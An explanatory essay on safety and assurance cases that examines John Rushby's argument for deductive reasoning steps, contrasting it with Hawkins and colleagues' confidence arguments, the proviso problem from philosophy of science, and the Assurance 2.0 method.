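# Deductive and Inductive Steps in Assurance Arguments, and the Inductive-Gap Argument

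## What an assurance argument is, and what makes a step deductive or inductive

An assurance case is a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system has some critical property such as safety or security. When the property is safety, engineers call the document a safety case. Developers write safety cases for nuclear reactors, railways, offshore oil platforms and medical devices, and regulators read them when deciding whether a system may operate. No amount of evidence about a complicated machine can prove that it will never do harm, so every safety case falls short of proof. Specialists disagree about whether the shortfall may lie only in the evidence or also in the reasoning from the evidence to the conclusion.

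### What a case is for, and who reads it

The UK Ministry of Defence defines a safety case as a structured argument that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" for a system's safety in a given application and environment. John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, starts from this definition in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases* (2020). The application and environment matter because a pump that is safe on a hospital ward may not be safe in a moving ambulance.

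An assurance case consists of a claim about the system, evidence, and an argument that the evidence is enough to establish the claim. The older way of assuring a system leaves out the argument. DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft, lists 71 objectives that developers of the most critical software must meet, but gives no explicit reason why meeting them is enough. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) points out that the committee behind the guidelines presumably had an argument in mind. An assurance case puts that argument in writing so that others can challenge it. Developers can choose their own analyses, but they have to justify the choice.

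The organisation that builds or runs the system normally produces the case, since it creates the risk and knows the design. The readers include engineers, independent assessors and certification authorities. Rushby's largest worry is that a one-off case may have no reviewers besides its developers and the regulator, whereas a whole industry scrutinises a shared guideline. Authors and reviewers both tend to look for information that confirms what they already believe. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, lists this confirmation bias among the weaknesses of current practice, together with assurance done after the fact and cases produced as a paperwork exercise. It therefore matters in practice whether reviewers can see clearly what to check in each step of an argument.

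### From narrative to tree

The British nuclear industry has written safety cases for its designs since the 1950s, following the Windscale accident of 1957, and legislation made them compulsory in 1965. Each was built around a prose account of the plant and the reasons for its design. In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens recommended that those who create a risk should be responsible for controlling it, and that regulations should set goals and leave the methods open. Major accidents at chemical plants in Flixborough, where 28 people died in 1974, and in Seveso in Italy led to a European directive that required safety reports from hazardous installations. Offshore oil kept an older permit system until 1988, when an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people and Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended safety cases there as well. According to Rushby, reportable accidents in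 the UK offshore industry fell by more than 75% within a decade. This before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of safety cases from that of everything else that changed after the disaster.

In the late 1970s Britain was considering an American reactor design that used computers for more of its functions, including the safety-critical shutdown system. The engineers working on the safety case found no good way to fit computer systems into it, so they began to require an explicit argument for how the evidence met the safety goals. These arguments were still written mostly in running prose. Wilson, Kelly and McDermid, researchers who studied industrial safety cases, wrote in 1995 that they always had to annotate and cross-reference the documents to extract the argument. During the 1990s practitioners therefore broke the argument into steps. Each step supports one local claim with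 evidence or with lower-level claims (subclaims), which have their own supporting steps. A diagram of the argument looks like a tree with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom, although one subclaim can support several others.

Two notations are widely used to draw these trees. The British firm Adelard developed Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), and the University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). In CAE, an argument node joins a claim to its subclaims, and the author is expected to write down why the subclaims are enough. In GSN, claims are called "goals" and references to evidence are called "solutions". An author may place a "strategy" between a goal and its subgoals, and may attach contexts, assumptions and justifications to goals or strategies.

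A GSN strategy serves a different purpose from CAE's argument node, though the two look similar. A typical strategy, "Argument by appeal to elimination of all hazards", names a way of dividing the goal, with one subgoal for each hazard. It is not a statement that could be true or false, so a reviewer cannot agree or disagree with it. In its guide to GSN, Adelard treats the strategy as optional and allows authors to link a goal directly to its subgoals when the audience will understand the approach. Rushby concludes that GSN strategies describe how an argument proceeds and do not state an inference, and he does not try to interpret them.

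The arrows in a GSN diagram still represent an inference. Under the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021), which users of the notation maintain through the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), linking two subgoals to a goal asserts that their truth is sufficient to establish the goal. Adding a strategy doesn't change that assertion. GSN doesn't require anyone to defend it, because justification elements, like strategies, are optional.

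### Deductive and inductive steps

Write the premises of a step as p₁, p₂, …, pₙ and its conclusion as c. The step is *deductive* if there is no possible situation in which all the premises are true and c is false. It is *inductive* if such a situation is possible, but the truth of the premises still gives good reason to believe c. In *On the Interpretation Of Assurance Case Arguments* (2015), Rushby marks the difference with a single word:

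- Deductive: p₁ AND p₂ AND … AND pₙ IMPLIES c
- Inductive: p₁ AND p₂ AND … AND pₙ SUGGESTS c

One of his examples, with some details added, is a deductive step. A system has to respond within 10 milliseconds. Its three subsystems run one after another and take at most 3, 4 and 2 milliseconds, and handing data between them takes at most 1 millisecond in total. If all of that is true, it follows by arithmetic that the system responds in time. Without the premise about handing over data, the step is inductive, because the handover could take 2 milliseconds and make the system late even though the remaining premises are true. The subsystems need at most 9 milliseconds, so an engineer who knows the hardware may still be fairly confident that the remaining time is enough.

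Both definitions concern the link between premises and conclusion, and neither requires the premises to be true. If the second subsystem actually takes 6 milliseconds, the system may respond late even though the reasoning was valid. A step is either deductive or not, whereas inductive support can range from very strong to very weak.

The word "inductive" can confuse readers because it has other meanings, and Rushby calls this overloading unfortunate. Mathematical induction is a deductive method, despite its name. It proves that a statement holds for every natural number by proving it for the first number and then proving that whenever it holds for one number, it holds for the next. In science, induction usually means inferring a general rule from limited observations, as when a thousand bolts survive a load and an engineer concludes that bolts of this type survive it. Such an inference is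 also inductive in the sense used for assurance cases, but that sense is wider, because it also covers steps that don't generalise from a sample but whose premises still don't guarantee their conclusion.

### The hazard example

Valentin Cassano and Tom Maibaum, of McMaster University in Canada, use a two-line safety argument in *Dotting the Is and Crossing the Ts*, a set of slides on when such arguments are properly formulated:

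> All identified system hazards have been mitigated. Therefore, the system is safe.

A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm, and mitigating it means making it rarer or less severe. Cassano and Maibaum compare the hazard argument with another that has the same conclusion: "Pigs can fly. Therefore, the system is safe." The premise about hazards gives the conclusion a good deal of support, while the premise about pigs gives it none. Arguing hazard by hazard is one of the most common ways to build a safety case.

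Still, the premise can be true of an unsafe system. The analysts may have missed a hazard, since the premise covers only the ones they identified. Two hazards that are each tolerable alone may be disastrous together. A mitigation may be too small. If a failure that kills people used to happen every month and now happens every year, it has been mitigated, but the system is not safe. Or the operator may use the system somewhere the analysts never considered. The step is inductive because in each of these possible situations the premise is true and the conclusion is false.

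People who write safety cases know about the first of these openings. SCSC's GSN standard illustrates the notation with a strategy of arguing over hazards, accompanied by the assumption that "All credible hazards have been identified". In GSN, an assumption is by definition a statement that the author intentionally leaves unsupported, so the diagram shows the most doubtful part of the reasoning without giving any support for it.

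Rushby treated the matter differently when he reworked a similar example from an earlier edition of the standard. He added a premise (a side-claim) that the only hazards are H1, H2 and H3, and supported it with a description of the hazard analysis. The other premises give the worst-case severity of H2 and H3, and state that the design eliminates H1, that H2 has a probability below 10⁻⁶ per year, and that H3 has a probability below 10⁻³ per year. He labelled the step from these premises to "all hazards eliminated or adequately mitigated" as deductive, then remarked that the label was wrong. The side-claim rules out other hazards, but the step still assumes that the three are independent and ignores their combinations. Rushby thinks the label is still worth having because it obliges reviewers to look for this kind of oversight. The example also counts a little against him, since a specialist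 trying to write a deductive step for a case with three hazards did not succeed at the first attempt.

### Reasoning steps, evidential steps and simple form

In the hazard argument, both the premise and the conclusion are claims. A step like this, from subclaims to a claim, is a *reasoning step*. Lower in the argument, the premises are evidence, such as observations and test results, and a step from evidence to a claim is an *evidential step*. For example, the claim that H2 has a probability below 10⁻⁶ per year rests on a fault-tree analysis, a calculation that works backwards from a failure to the combinations of component faults that could cause it.

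Rushby separates evidential steps from reasoning steps because people have to judge them differently. In an evidential step, the evidence accumulates. Test results add some weight to a claim, an expert review adds more, and people judge whether the total is enough. In a reasoning step, the subclaims form a conjunction, so the conclusion needs every one of them. Evidential steps therefore depend on what people know about the actual system, while reasoning steps depend on logic.

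Many arguments mix the two. Rushby gives a deliberately trivial case in which the top claim is that a piece of software is correct. One support for it is a subclaim that the software has had adequate testing, which rests on the test results and on a description of how the testers chose the tests and how much they covered. The other support is a piece of evidence attached directly to the top claim, namely version-management records confirming that the deployed software is the software that the testers examined. The top step thus has a subclaim and an item of evidence side by side. To separate them, the author inserts a new subclaim above the records, stating what the records are there to establish. The argument then has three steps, none of them mixed:

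| Kind of step | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential | Test results; description of test selection and coverage | The software has had adequate testing |
| Evidential | Version-management records | The deployed software is the software that the testers examined |
| Reasoning | The two conclusions above | The software is correct |

An argument is in *simple form* when every step rests either on subclaims alone or on evidence alone. Authors can convert any argument to simple form by adding subclaims in this way. All the doubts remain after the conversion, but each now belongs to a particular step. For example, doubt about whether the records are correct now belongs only to the second step.

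The conversion also does not make the reasoning step deductive, because software can pass a well-chosen set of tests and still contain a fault that none of them reached. The author could define "adequate testing" so strictly that correctness follows, but then the test results would have to support a much stronger subclaim.

### The question in dispute

Both sides accept that an assurance case as a whole is inductive. Tests cover a fraction of what a system might encounter, reviewers overlook things, and measurements have errors. Rushby states that even when the interior steps are deductive, the evidential steps leave room for doubt, and so the complete argument does too.

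Writers disagree about whether an interior reasoning step is acceptable if its claim could be false even when all its subclaims are true. Rushby holds that it is not, and that an author who cannot exclude this possibility has more work to do. His main reason is that reviewers of a deductive step know they have to decide whether the subclaims imply the claim. He also argues that an inductive step contains a gap whose size nobody can estimate. He has called his proposal radical, and he concedes that most other treatments of assurance arguments ask only that the subclaims strongly suggest the claim. Some writers go further and hold that complexity and uncertainty make deductive assurance arguments impossible.

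SCSC sides with the majority in its advice to reviewers, describing assurance arguments as "generally inductive" and cautioning against chasing "an unattainable deductive argument". This fits awkwardly with its own definition of the arrows, under which true subgoals are sufficient to establish the goal. "Sufficient" could mean that the subgoals guarantee the goal, or that they are enough to satisfy a reasonable engineer. If it means a guarantee, someone reviewing the hazard argument must send it back until its premises exclude missed hazards, dangerous combinations and weak mitigations, and then ask whether the evidence supports those stronger premises. If it means enough for a reasonable engineer, the reviewer may pass the step as it stands, provided that the list of hazards and the work done on them look good enough.

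## The inductive-gap argument, premise by premise

A reviewer who sends the hazard argument back for stronger premises needs a reason not to pass it. One of Rushby's reasons is that an inductive step leaves something out, and since nobody can tell how much, nobody can tell whether the step is good enough for the decision that depends on it. He published this argument in a long report and a workshop paper in 2015, and headed it "The Inductive Gap" on his workshop slides. He gave two further reasons there for wanting deductive steps: logicians have proposed several ways of interpreting inductive steps without agreeing on any of them, and reviewers cannot check inductive steps one at a time.

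### Two schemas and five premises

The argument starts from an inductive step of the usual form:

- p₁ AND p₂ AND … AND pₙ SUGGESTS c

Rushby assumes that any such step is "almost" deductive, and that adding some missing premise *a* would complete it:

- a AND p₁ AND p₂ AND … AND pₙ IMPLIES c

*a* may combine several missing premises, and the author may have to reword the original premises if they conflict with it. Rushby notes that the author could instead keep the premises and weaken the conclusion to "c, or *a* is false", which is logically equivalent. In the hazard argument, *a* would have to rule out missed hazards, dangerous combinations, weak mitigations and use in an environment the analysts did not consider.

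He gets from these schemas to his conclusion in a single paragraph. With the premises numbered, it runs as follows:

1. Every inductive step worth taking seriously has a repair *a* that would make it deductive.
2. Doubt about the step is doubt about *a*.
3. An author who knew anything about *a* would have added it to the argument.
4. The author of an inductive step has not added *a*.
5. Nobody can estimate their doubt about something of which they are ignorant.

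Premises 3 and 4 imply that the author is ignorant of *a*. Together with premises 2 and 5, this implies that the author can't estimate the doubt in the step.

Premise 1 is true, but almost trivially, because adding "if the subclaims are true, the claim is true" repairs any step, even an absurd one. Rushby means a more informative repair, since he says that a step must be fallacious if we cannot even imagine one. He doesn't apply this consistently. His longer report considers a step that remains inductive after close scrutiny because the reviewers won't agree that the subclaims imply the claim but can't say what is missing. Rushby doesn't call such a step fallacious. He says that he knows of no rigorous way to measure the doubt, and suggests that reviewers might weigh the subclaims as they would evidence.

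Premise 2 needs a correction. Write *p* for all the original premises together. Since *a* and *p* guarantee *c*, any situation in which *p* is true and *c* is false must be one in which *a* is false. Therefore:

- P(c is false, given p) ≤ P(a is false, given p)

The doubt about the step is thus at most the doubt about *a*, and the two are equal only if *a* is no stronger than the step requires. For example, analysts may miss a hazard that the existing safeguards happen to cover. Then "the analysts found every hazard" is false, but the system is still safe. The correction makes estimation easier, because a regulator who can put even a rough upper limit on the doubt about *a* can use the same limit for the doubt about the step.

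### When the author knows what is missing

Premise 3 describes how a responsible author behaves. If we knew anything about *a*, Rushby writes, it would be "irresponsible not to add it", and since we did not add it, we must be ignorant of it. But people sometimes leave out things they know, from haste or because everyone on the project knows them too. A reader can infer the author's ignorance from a missing premise only if the author is conscientious.

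A variant of the timing example, invented for this report, shows the difference this makes. The three subsystems need at most 9 milliseconds in total, and the system has to respond within 10. Suppose that the manufacturer fitted each unit with one of two data buses. The fast bus needs at most 1 millisecond for all the handovers, and the slow one may need 2. The unit on the bench is sealed, but purchasing records show that 98 of the 100 units in its batch have the fast bus. An engineer who argues from the subsystem times alone to a timely response takes an inductive step. She knows exactly which premise is missing, that this unit has the fast bus, and she can put her doubt about it at 2%.

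Rushby would tell her to write the premise down and cite the records. This is good advice, and following it makes the step deductive. However, her doubt was 2% both before and after she wrote the premise down, so she could estimate the doubt in the inductive version. The argument supports a rule for authors more than a fact about inductive steps. If authors always state the missing premises they know of, the only inductive steps left will be those with gaps that nobody understands.

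The engineer might hesitate to assert without qualification that the unit has the fast bus when she is only 98% sure. Under Rushby's scheme she may do so if the records pass the threshold set for evidence, because the scheme requires deduction when reasoning from claims but lets people weigh evidence. Assurance 2.0, a later method for building assurance cases, gives her another option. In a summary of the method, Rushby (2024) allows claims to state probabilities, such as a probability of failure on demand below 10⁻⁴. She could then claim that the unit has the fast bus with a probability of at least 98%. Her conclusion would also have to include the probability, because the claim implies only that the system responds in time with a probability of at least 98%.

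Authors who don't know *a* at first may also discover it later. Rushby gives an example from DO-178C, where developers of aircraft software have to show that its high-level requirements correctly represent the requirements of the surrounding system. One subclaim is that the high-level requirements comply with the system requirements. A reviewer might imagine software requirements that specify some behaviour the system requirements don't mention. Compliance doesn't exclude this, so the argument relies on a second subclaim to do so, that the high-level requirements are traceable to the system requirements. The reviewer can then ask whether "traceable" covers only conditions that someone wrote out explicitly, or also the actions under an "else" clause, which apply when no explicit condition does. In answering, the author can make the subclaim more precise and close the gap. Rushby expects that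 strenuous challenge of this kind will usually turn inductive steps into deductive ones. If he is right, authors who don't know *a* at first will often learn it as they work on the argument.

### Two hundred hazard analyses

Premise 5 has a different weakness, which is that people can often estimate how frequently something is missing without knowing what it is. Suppose a company has records of 200 hazard analyses, all done by one method on broadly similar systems, and 6 of them were later found to have missed a serious hazard. Someone reviewing the next analysis would not know which hazard might be missing, but could still estimate the chance that a serious one is missing at about 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 6%. Like the sealed unit, this example does not come from a published source.

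The estimate is rough. Some of the other 194 analyses may have missed hazards that have not yet been discovered, so the true rate is more likely to be above 3% than below it. The new system may also differ from the old ones in relevant ways, which is a serious concern if it is novel. Still, an estimate of "a few percent, perhaps higher" is more useful to a regulator than no estimate.

The example also shows that "ignorant" is ambiguous. An author may be unable to state the missing premise, or may be able to state it ("the analysts found every serious hazard") but unable to say which hazard would make it false. The reviewer of the next analysis is ignorant only in the second sense, and the company's record is directly relevant to whether the premise is true.

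A deductivist will answer that the record is therefore evidence for the side-claim *a*, that the analysts found every serious hazard, and that both belong in the argument. On this view, the author should state *a*, cite the record in its support, and let the reviewers decide whether 6 misses in 200 is good enough. Rushby took this position in 2020. He accepted that analysts may overlook a hazard, and proposed to turn doubts about the reasoning step into an assessment of the evidence for the hazard analysis. That assessment would cover the method, the diligence of the people applying it, and its "historical effectiveness", which the company's record measures. He denied that this was a trick, because authors who may use inductive steps do not have to justify how close to deductive their steps are.

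The reply is reasonable, but it gives up premise 5 because it relies on an estimate of a doubt that nobody was supposed to be able to estimate. It also leaves that doubt unchanged at about 3%. The case for deductive steps must then rest on how they help authors and reviewers. An author who must state that the analysts found every serious hazard will probably look for the record, and a reviewer who reads the statement knows what to ask for. If the premise stays unwritten, nobody has to look or ask.

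The deductivist has more trouble with a record about steps than with one about hazard lists. Suppose 200 steps of some kind passed review and all their subclaims were true, but 6 led to false conclusions, each for a different, unforeseen reason. The reviewers of the next step can again estimate the doubt at about 3%. But the only premise that would cover all six failures is something like "nothing else goes wrong here", and it is hard to see how a reviewer could check that or what the author would gain by adding it.

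### Reviewing one step at a time

Rushby's argument from modular review doesn't depend on whether anyone can estimate a gap. Assurance cases are generally too large for one person to take in, so reviewers have to review them in pieces. If the steps are deductive, they can do this in two passes. They first check each step by itself to see whether its subclaims imply its claim. They then check each claim by itself to see whether it has the same meaning in the step that establishes it as in the steps that use it.

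He argues that an inductive step spoils the first pass. The step's author admits to a gap and must believe either that it is insignificant or that something elsewhere in the case takes care of it. If the gap is insignificant, the author could have called the step deductive. If something elsewhere takes care of it, a reviewer can't judge the step without looking there too, and the review is no longer modular.

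By the strict definition, a step with even a tiny gap is not deductive, which is a problem for the first half of this dilemma. Rushby uses the label more loosely. He says that a deductive step may have unknown conditions, but its author is confident of having identified "the only ones that matter". In this usage, calling a step "deductive" means that its author is confident the remaining exceptions are negligible, and a deductive step differs from a very strong inductive one only in degree.

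The dilemma also leaves out gaps that are too big to ignore but have a known limit (this too is a constructed test, not a published objection). Suppose the author writes next to a step that steps of this kind have failed about 3% of the time, and attaches the record. A reviewer can check the record and the limit without opening any other part of the case, so the dilemma doesn't apply to that step. Whether another 3% is tolerable for the case as a whole does depend on the other steps, since doubts can add up along a chain. But the same is true of Rushby's own method, which allows some doubt in every evidential step, so someone has to decide whether the total is tolerable. If the author merely calls the gap small, with no record or other support, the dilemma still applies because the reviewer has nothing to check.

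Some engineers would openly accept the other half of the dilemma. In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (2011), Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues use the example of a hypothetical insulin pump, where one doubt is whether a commercial word processor might have corrupted the pump's design document. They tolerate this doubt partly because no users have reported such faults, and partly because testing of the finished pump, described elsewhere in the case, would expose any difference between the pump and the document. A reviewer who sees only the step that cites the document can't tell whether tolerating the doubt is reasonable.

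Hawkins and colleagues know that they are giving up step-by-step review, and they ask authors to justify such compensation at the level of the whole case. They also want someone to check whether several lines of argument share one underlying weakness. This is a fair point against relying on modular review alone, because a reviewer who checks steps one by one may not notice that the premises of two flawless deductive steps depend on the same faulty test equipment.

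### Confidence claims and where to attach them

Engineers who accept inductive steps often try to strengthen them with confidence claims, which make an argument stronger if true but don't invalidate it if false. Rushby finds examples in DO-178C, such as the objective that the high-level requirements should be verifiable. Unverifiable requirements might still be the right ones, so the argument that they match the system requirements doesn't strictly need this objective. But if the requirements are verifiable, people's checks on them are more trustworthy.

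Rushby asks what confidence claims contribute logically to a reasoning step, and finds little. Some remove a source of doubt by narrowing the circumstances to ones in which the subclaims imply the claim, even though they don't in general. These are missing premises, and the author should add them as such. Others explain why the reasoning is sound, and Rushby would put that explanation in a written justification beside the step. Rushby suspects that the rest serve no purpose. Since there is no way to tell when an argument has enough of them, authors are tempted to keep adding more "just in case".

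Hawkins and colleagues had made the same complaint four years earlier, describing the results as "voluminous, rambling, ad infinitum arguments". They blamed mixing two kinds of argument in one structure. They propose writing a safety argument that deals only with hazards and how the design controls them, and a separate confidence argument that gives the reasons for trusting the safety argument. Assurance claim points connect the two. In a GSN diagram, each point is a small black rectangle on a link, marking where a piece of the confidence argument belongs. It can sit on a link between a claim and its subclaims, or on a link to evidence or to background information such as a list of hazards.

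At each point the author has to show that there are grounds for believing what the link asserts, that the author has identified the remaining uncertainties, and that these are small enough to accept. For each uncertainty, the author argues that unfavourable evidence is unlikely to exist, or that it would not weaken the safety argument much if it did, or both.

Hawkins and colleagues give some guidance on how to assess what the confidence claims contribute, although Rushby objects that they give none. They tell authors to have experts judge how likely an assertion is to be false and how much that would damage the main argument, and to weigh the cost of reducing the uncertainty against the risk of leaving it. This guidance ends in expert judgement, and they leave any numbers to people who believe that numbers would help. They also reject premise 5 in practice, because they ask authors to identify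 the uncertainties in an inference and judge their importance. Hawkins and colleagues regard inductive arguments as typical of safety cases and expect people to be able to say something useful about the gaps.

Rushby has the stronger case on the central example, though. One of the claim points on the insulin pump concerns whether the list of credible hazards is complete and correct. Hawkins and colleagues say that leaving out a hazard might invalidate the safety claim. But a confidence claim is by definition one whose falsity would not invalidate the argument, so the completeness of the list is a premise, and the safety argument should state it. The worry about the word processor, by contrast, concerns how far to trust a piece of evidence, and Rushby does not object to including supporting items of that kind among the evidence. His criticism therefore applies mainly to claim points on the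 links between claims.

Another claim point is attached to such a link, from the mitigation of the five listed hazards (low blood sugar, high blood sugar, electric shock, infection and allergic reaction) to the safety of the pump. Hawkins and colleagues call this part of the confidence argument "simple to construct", because arguing over hazards is a widely accepted strategy in safety engineering. This reason appeals to custom and does not rule out a dangerous combination of two hazards that are each under control. To make the step deductive, an author would at least have to state that no such combination exists.

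Lower in the same example, they divide insulin infusions into those the patient commanded and those the patient did not. This division is logically complete, and they suggest that the confidence argument might say so. They then note that some pumps accept commands over Bluetooth, so an attacker could send one. Unless the definition of "commanded" settles how to classify such an infusion, the two subclaims may fail to deal with it, even though the division is logically complete.

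In practice, engineers have sided with Hawkins and colleagues. SCSC added claim points to the third version of its GSN standard in 2021, and the later paper *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments* still illustrates them with the question of why anyone should believe that all the hazards are known. Adoption shows that engineers find claim points convenient, but the evidence that they improve safety arguments is weaker, since the original paper reports only "preliminary experience" of clearer and smaller arguments.

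### The proviso problem

The most serious objection to deductive steps comes from the philosophy of science, and Rushby raises it against his own position. The law that a metal bar expands in proportion to the rise in its temperature fails if someone is hammering the bar at one end, or if a rigid casing encloses part of it, and one could list such exceptions indefinitely. The example comes from Lange's *Natural Laws and the Problem of Provisos* (1993). If no finite list of conditions makes even this simple law strictly true, engineers can hardly expect to complete the list for a claim about a reactor or an aircraft. However many premises they add, they may have overlooked another, so it seems that honest authors should label every reasoning step as inductive.

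Rushby traces the problem to the philosopher Carl Hempel. Hempel (1988), in *Provisoes*, considers two bar magnets hanging close together on long threads. The theory of magnetism leads one to expect that they will settle into a straight line. They won't if there is another strong magnetic field nearby, or a draught, and nothing in the theory guarantees that there is neither. Whoever makes the prediction therefore relies on an unstated assumption that no disturbing factor is present. Hempel calls such an assumption a proviso and represents the full inference like this, with P for the proviso, S₁ for the initial conditions, T for the theory and S₂ for the prediction:

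- (P AND S₁ AND T) → S₂

This has the same form as Rushby's repaired step, with the proviso in the place of *a*. Hempel describes provisos as assumptions of completeness. A proviso is the assumption that the stated conditions cover everything that affects the outcome, whether or not anyone knows about it, rather than the assumption that those conditions are true.

An unknown unknown may be discovered when predictions fail, or it may remain unknown even after people have good reason to suspect that it is there. Before 1846, predictions of the orbit of Uranus from Newton's theory were going wrong. Astronomers guessed that an unknown body was pulling on the planet, and then they found Neptune. Robert Millikan measured the electric charge on oil drops, and when Felix Ehrenhaft got results that contradicted his, Millikan suggested that dust on the drops, evaporation or weak batteries were to blame.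 Ehrenhaft took great pains to exclude such disturbances and still got deviant results, and according to Hempel nobody ever fully determined why.

Hempel also considered whether probabilities could replace provisos, so that a theory would predict only that the magnets will probably line up. He thought they couldn't, because the theory of magnetism contains no information about how often draughts or stray fields occur. Similarly, the 3% estimate comes from a record of what happened in 200 hazard analyses, and couldn't be derived from the theory behind the analysis method. Without such a record, Rushby's pessimism about estimating gaps is much more plausible.

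Rushby cites philosophers who reject the problem, but their work supports him only in part. Earman, Roberts and Smith (2002), in *Ceteris Paribus Lost*, reply that the list of exceptions for the metal bar is endless only if one refuses to use the vocabulary of physics. In that vocabulary, the hammer, the casing and everything similar are covered by the single condition that no external stresses act on the bar's boundary while it heats up. Earman and Roberts (1999), in *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos*, had already argued that the endless list was Lange's problem and that people had misread Hempel, whose provisos can be written out in full. For two bodies in orbit, the proviso is that the total force on each equals the gravitational pull of the other.

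Engineers may likewise be able to replace an endless list of causes with a premise about a quantity. For example, "All other hazards together contribute less than 10⁻⁶ deaths per year" is a finite premise that covers even hazards nobody has thought of. But stating a condition doesn't establish that it holds. Someone still has to find out whether there are stresses on this particular bar, or what the unlisted hazards of this particular plant add up to.

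Earman and colleagues also defend strict laws only for fundamental physics. They hold that provisos belong not to the laws themselves but to the application of a theory to a concrete system, where the conditions can fail. An assurance case is such an application. Earman and Roberts argue that sciences outside fundamental physics are unlikely to find laws without exceptions, and safety engineering is far from fundamental physics. So even if fundamental physics has strict laws, the problem remains for assurance cases. *Hempel's Provisos and Ceteris Paribus Clauses* (2011) disputes their separation of Hempel's problem from Lange's, arguing that the two belong to a single cluster.

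Rushby first replies that authors who call every step inductive would achieve "philosophical purity but no actionable insight", since they can't estimate the size of the unknown unknowns, and that they would lose the benefits of deductive reasoning. The weak point is the claim about estimating, for which he refers back to the gap argument. Authors can make an estimate if a track record exists, and a regulator could act on it. The reply is much stronger when there is no track record, as with a machine unlike any before it. Reviewers then learn nothing from the label "inductive", because they already know that the authors may have forgotten something.

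Rushby's second reply is about psychology. Someone who writes an inductive step says that the claim holds under these provisos but that there may be others, while someone who writes a deductive step says that it holds under these provisos, "and this is where we make our stand". Rushby admits that the deductive stance is hubris as philosophy, but he thinks it is right for assurance because a definite assertion alerts reviewers and requires the author to justify it more strongly. Earman and Roberts give this view some support. They worry that scientists who protect a law with an unspoken "unless something interferes" can decide after the fact what counts as interference, as some critics accuse psychoanalysts of doing, and they want the content of a law fixed before anyone tests it. Open-ended exceptions in a safety claim make it easy to do the same after an accident.

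Whether reviewers work harder on a step marked deductive is an empirical question. They might instead relax, assuming that its logic guarantees the conclusion. Rushby's three-hazard example, where the label was wrong, could support either view. He caught the error, but he wrote the step and knew where to look.

By 2020 Rushby had added a third reply, that the proviso problem is another form of the problem of missed hazards and has the same solution. The argument's author claims explicitly that the stated assumptions are sufficient and supports the claim with evidence. This gives reviewers something to examine, but it doesn't reduce the number of unknown unknowns, and the evidence that nothing important was missed will often be a description of how much effort people put into looking.

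Rushby names Cassano and colleagues, and Chechik and colleagues, among those who hold that complexity and uncertainty rule out deductive steps altogether. He "emphatically" disagrees, because he sees managing complexity and uncertainty as the purpose of an assurance case and his method confines the uncertainty to the evidence.

### Strong premises with weak support

Rushby anticipates two more practical objections, the milder being that deductive steps are very hard to write. He answers that assurance is hard, so when inductive steps make an argument seem easier, the difficulty may just be hidden. Authors can also choose most of their subclaims, much as a mathematician can make a proof manageable by choosing good intermediate results. He speculates that this will work better for software correctness than for the safety of whole systems, and says that experiments are needed.

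The other objection is that premises strong enough to guarantee a claim may be poorly supported. An author might do better with modest premises that have good evidence, even if they only suggest the claim. Rushby calls this a false dilemma. He says neither argument is satisfactory, and if nobody can build a better one for the system as designed, "we should change its design".

Suppose the evidence makes it 99% probable that the engineers dealt with every hazard on the list and, if they did, 97% probable that the list is complete and nothing else stands in the way of safety. An inductive step uses only the first claim as its premise, at 99%, and leaves a 3% gap in the reasoning. The premise of a deductive step has to combine both claims, so its probability is 0.99 × 0.97, or about 96%. The evidence supports the conclusion equally well either way, but if the regulator requires 98% for every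 premise, only the inductive step is acceptable.

Rushby comes close to saying this himself when he discusses how to relax an assurance case for less critical software. He approves of accepting weaker evidence for a strong claim, but disapproves of using the same evidence to support a weaker claim that only suggests the conclusion. He grants that someone could see no difference between the two. He justifies the distinction as "pragmatic", on the grounds that there is a rigorous procedure for evaluating deductive steps and none for inductive ones.

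Changing the design is sometimes excellent advice. If nobody can show that an insulin pump's software will never command an overdose, the manufacturer can add a mechanical limit on the dose, which gives the argument's author a strong premise that is easy to support. Hawkins and colleagues recommend similar changes, such as a hardware backup for software that nobody can verify well enough. They treat redesign as one option alongside restricting how people use the system, adding an independent source of evidence and doing more tests, and they weigh the cost of each against the risk it removes. For a plant that has been running for thirty years, a new design may be very expensive. Redesign also cannot support the premise that the analysts have found every hazard, because a new design needs a new hazard analysis, which may miss something too.

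## Side-claims and the missing premise

Anyone who tells authors to state the missing premise should also tell them what form it should take and what would support it. Rushby has worked on both with Robin Bloomfield, a co-founder of Adelard, as part of a method they call Assurance 2.0. In *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), they ask for steps that are "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary". An author who can't find a deductive step has to acknowledge the gap and give it special attention.

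### Five kinds of step

Authors of conventional assurance cases can give a step any shape they like. Bloomfield and Rushby think this freedom bewilders people, so they allow only five kinds of step:

| Kind of step | What the author does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concretion | Makes a vague claim precise | "The shutdown system is reliable" becomes "it fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000" |
| Substitution | Infers a claim from one about a different property, or about a different description of the system | The source code is correct, so the compiled program is correct |
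| Decomposition | Splits a claim over a list, such as components, periods of time or hazards | One subclaim for each hazard |
| Calculation | Works out a value in the claim from values in the subclaims | The system's response time, from those of its subsystems |
| Evidence incorporation | Supports a claim with evidence | A test report supports a claim about how many tests the system passed |

Evidence incorporation is an evidential step, and the other four are reasoning steps. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) forbids linking one claim directly to another, which GSN allows. An argument node with a written justification must connect them.

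Limiting authors to five kinds of step helps reviewers know what to ask, because each kind tends to fail in its own ways, but it doesn't close any gaps. Suppose a manufacturer claims that a device contains no lead because none of its components does. The argument holds only if the list includes everything in the device, down to the solder. The property must also carry over from the parts to the whole, as "contains no lead" does and "weighs less than a kilogram" does not. Safety often doesn't carry over, since two components that are safe alone can be dangerous together.

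### The logical form

In Assurance 2.0, the author puts conditions like these into a side-claim. Bloomfield and Rushby give the resulting step this form:

- side-claim IMPLIES (subclaims IMPLY claim)

They note that this is equivalent to a single implication, with the side-claim and the subclaims joined in one conjunction:

- (side-claim AND subclaims) IMPLIES claim

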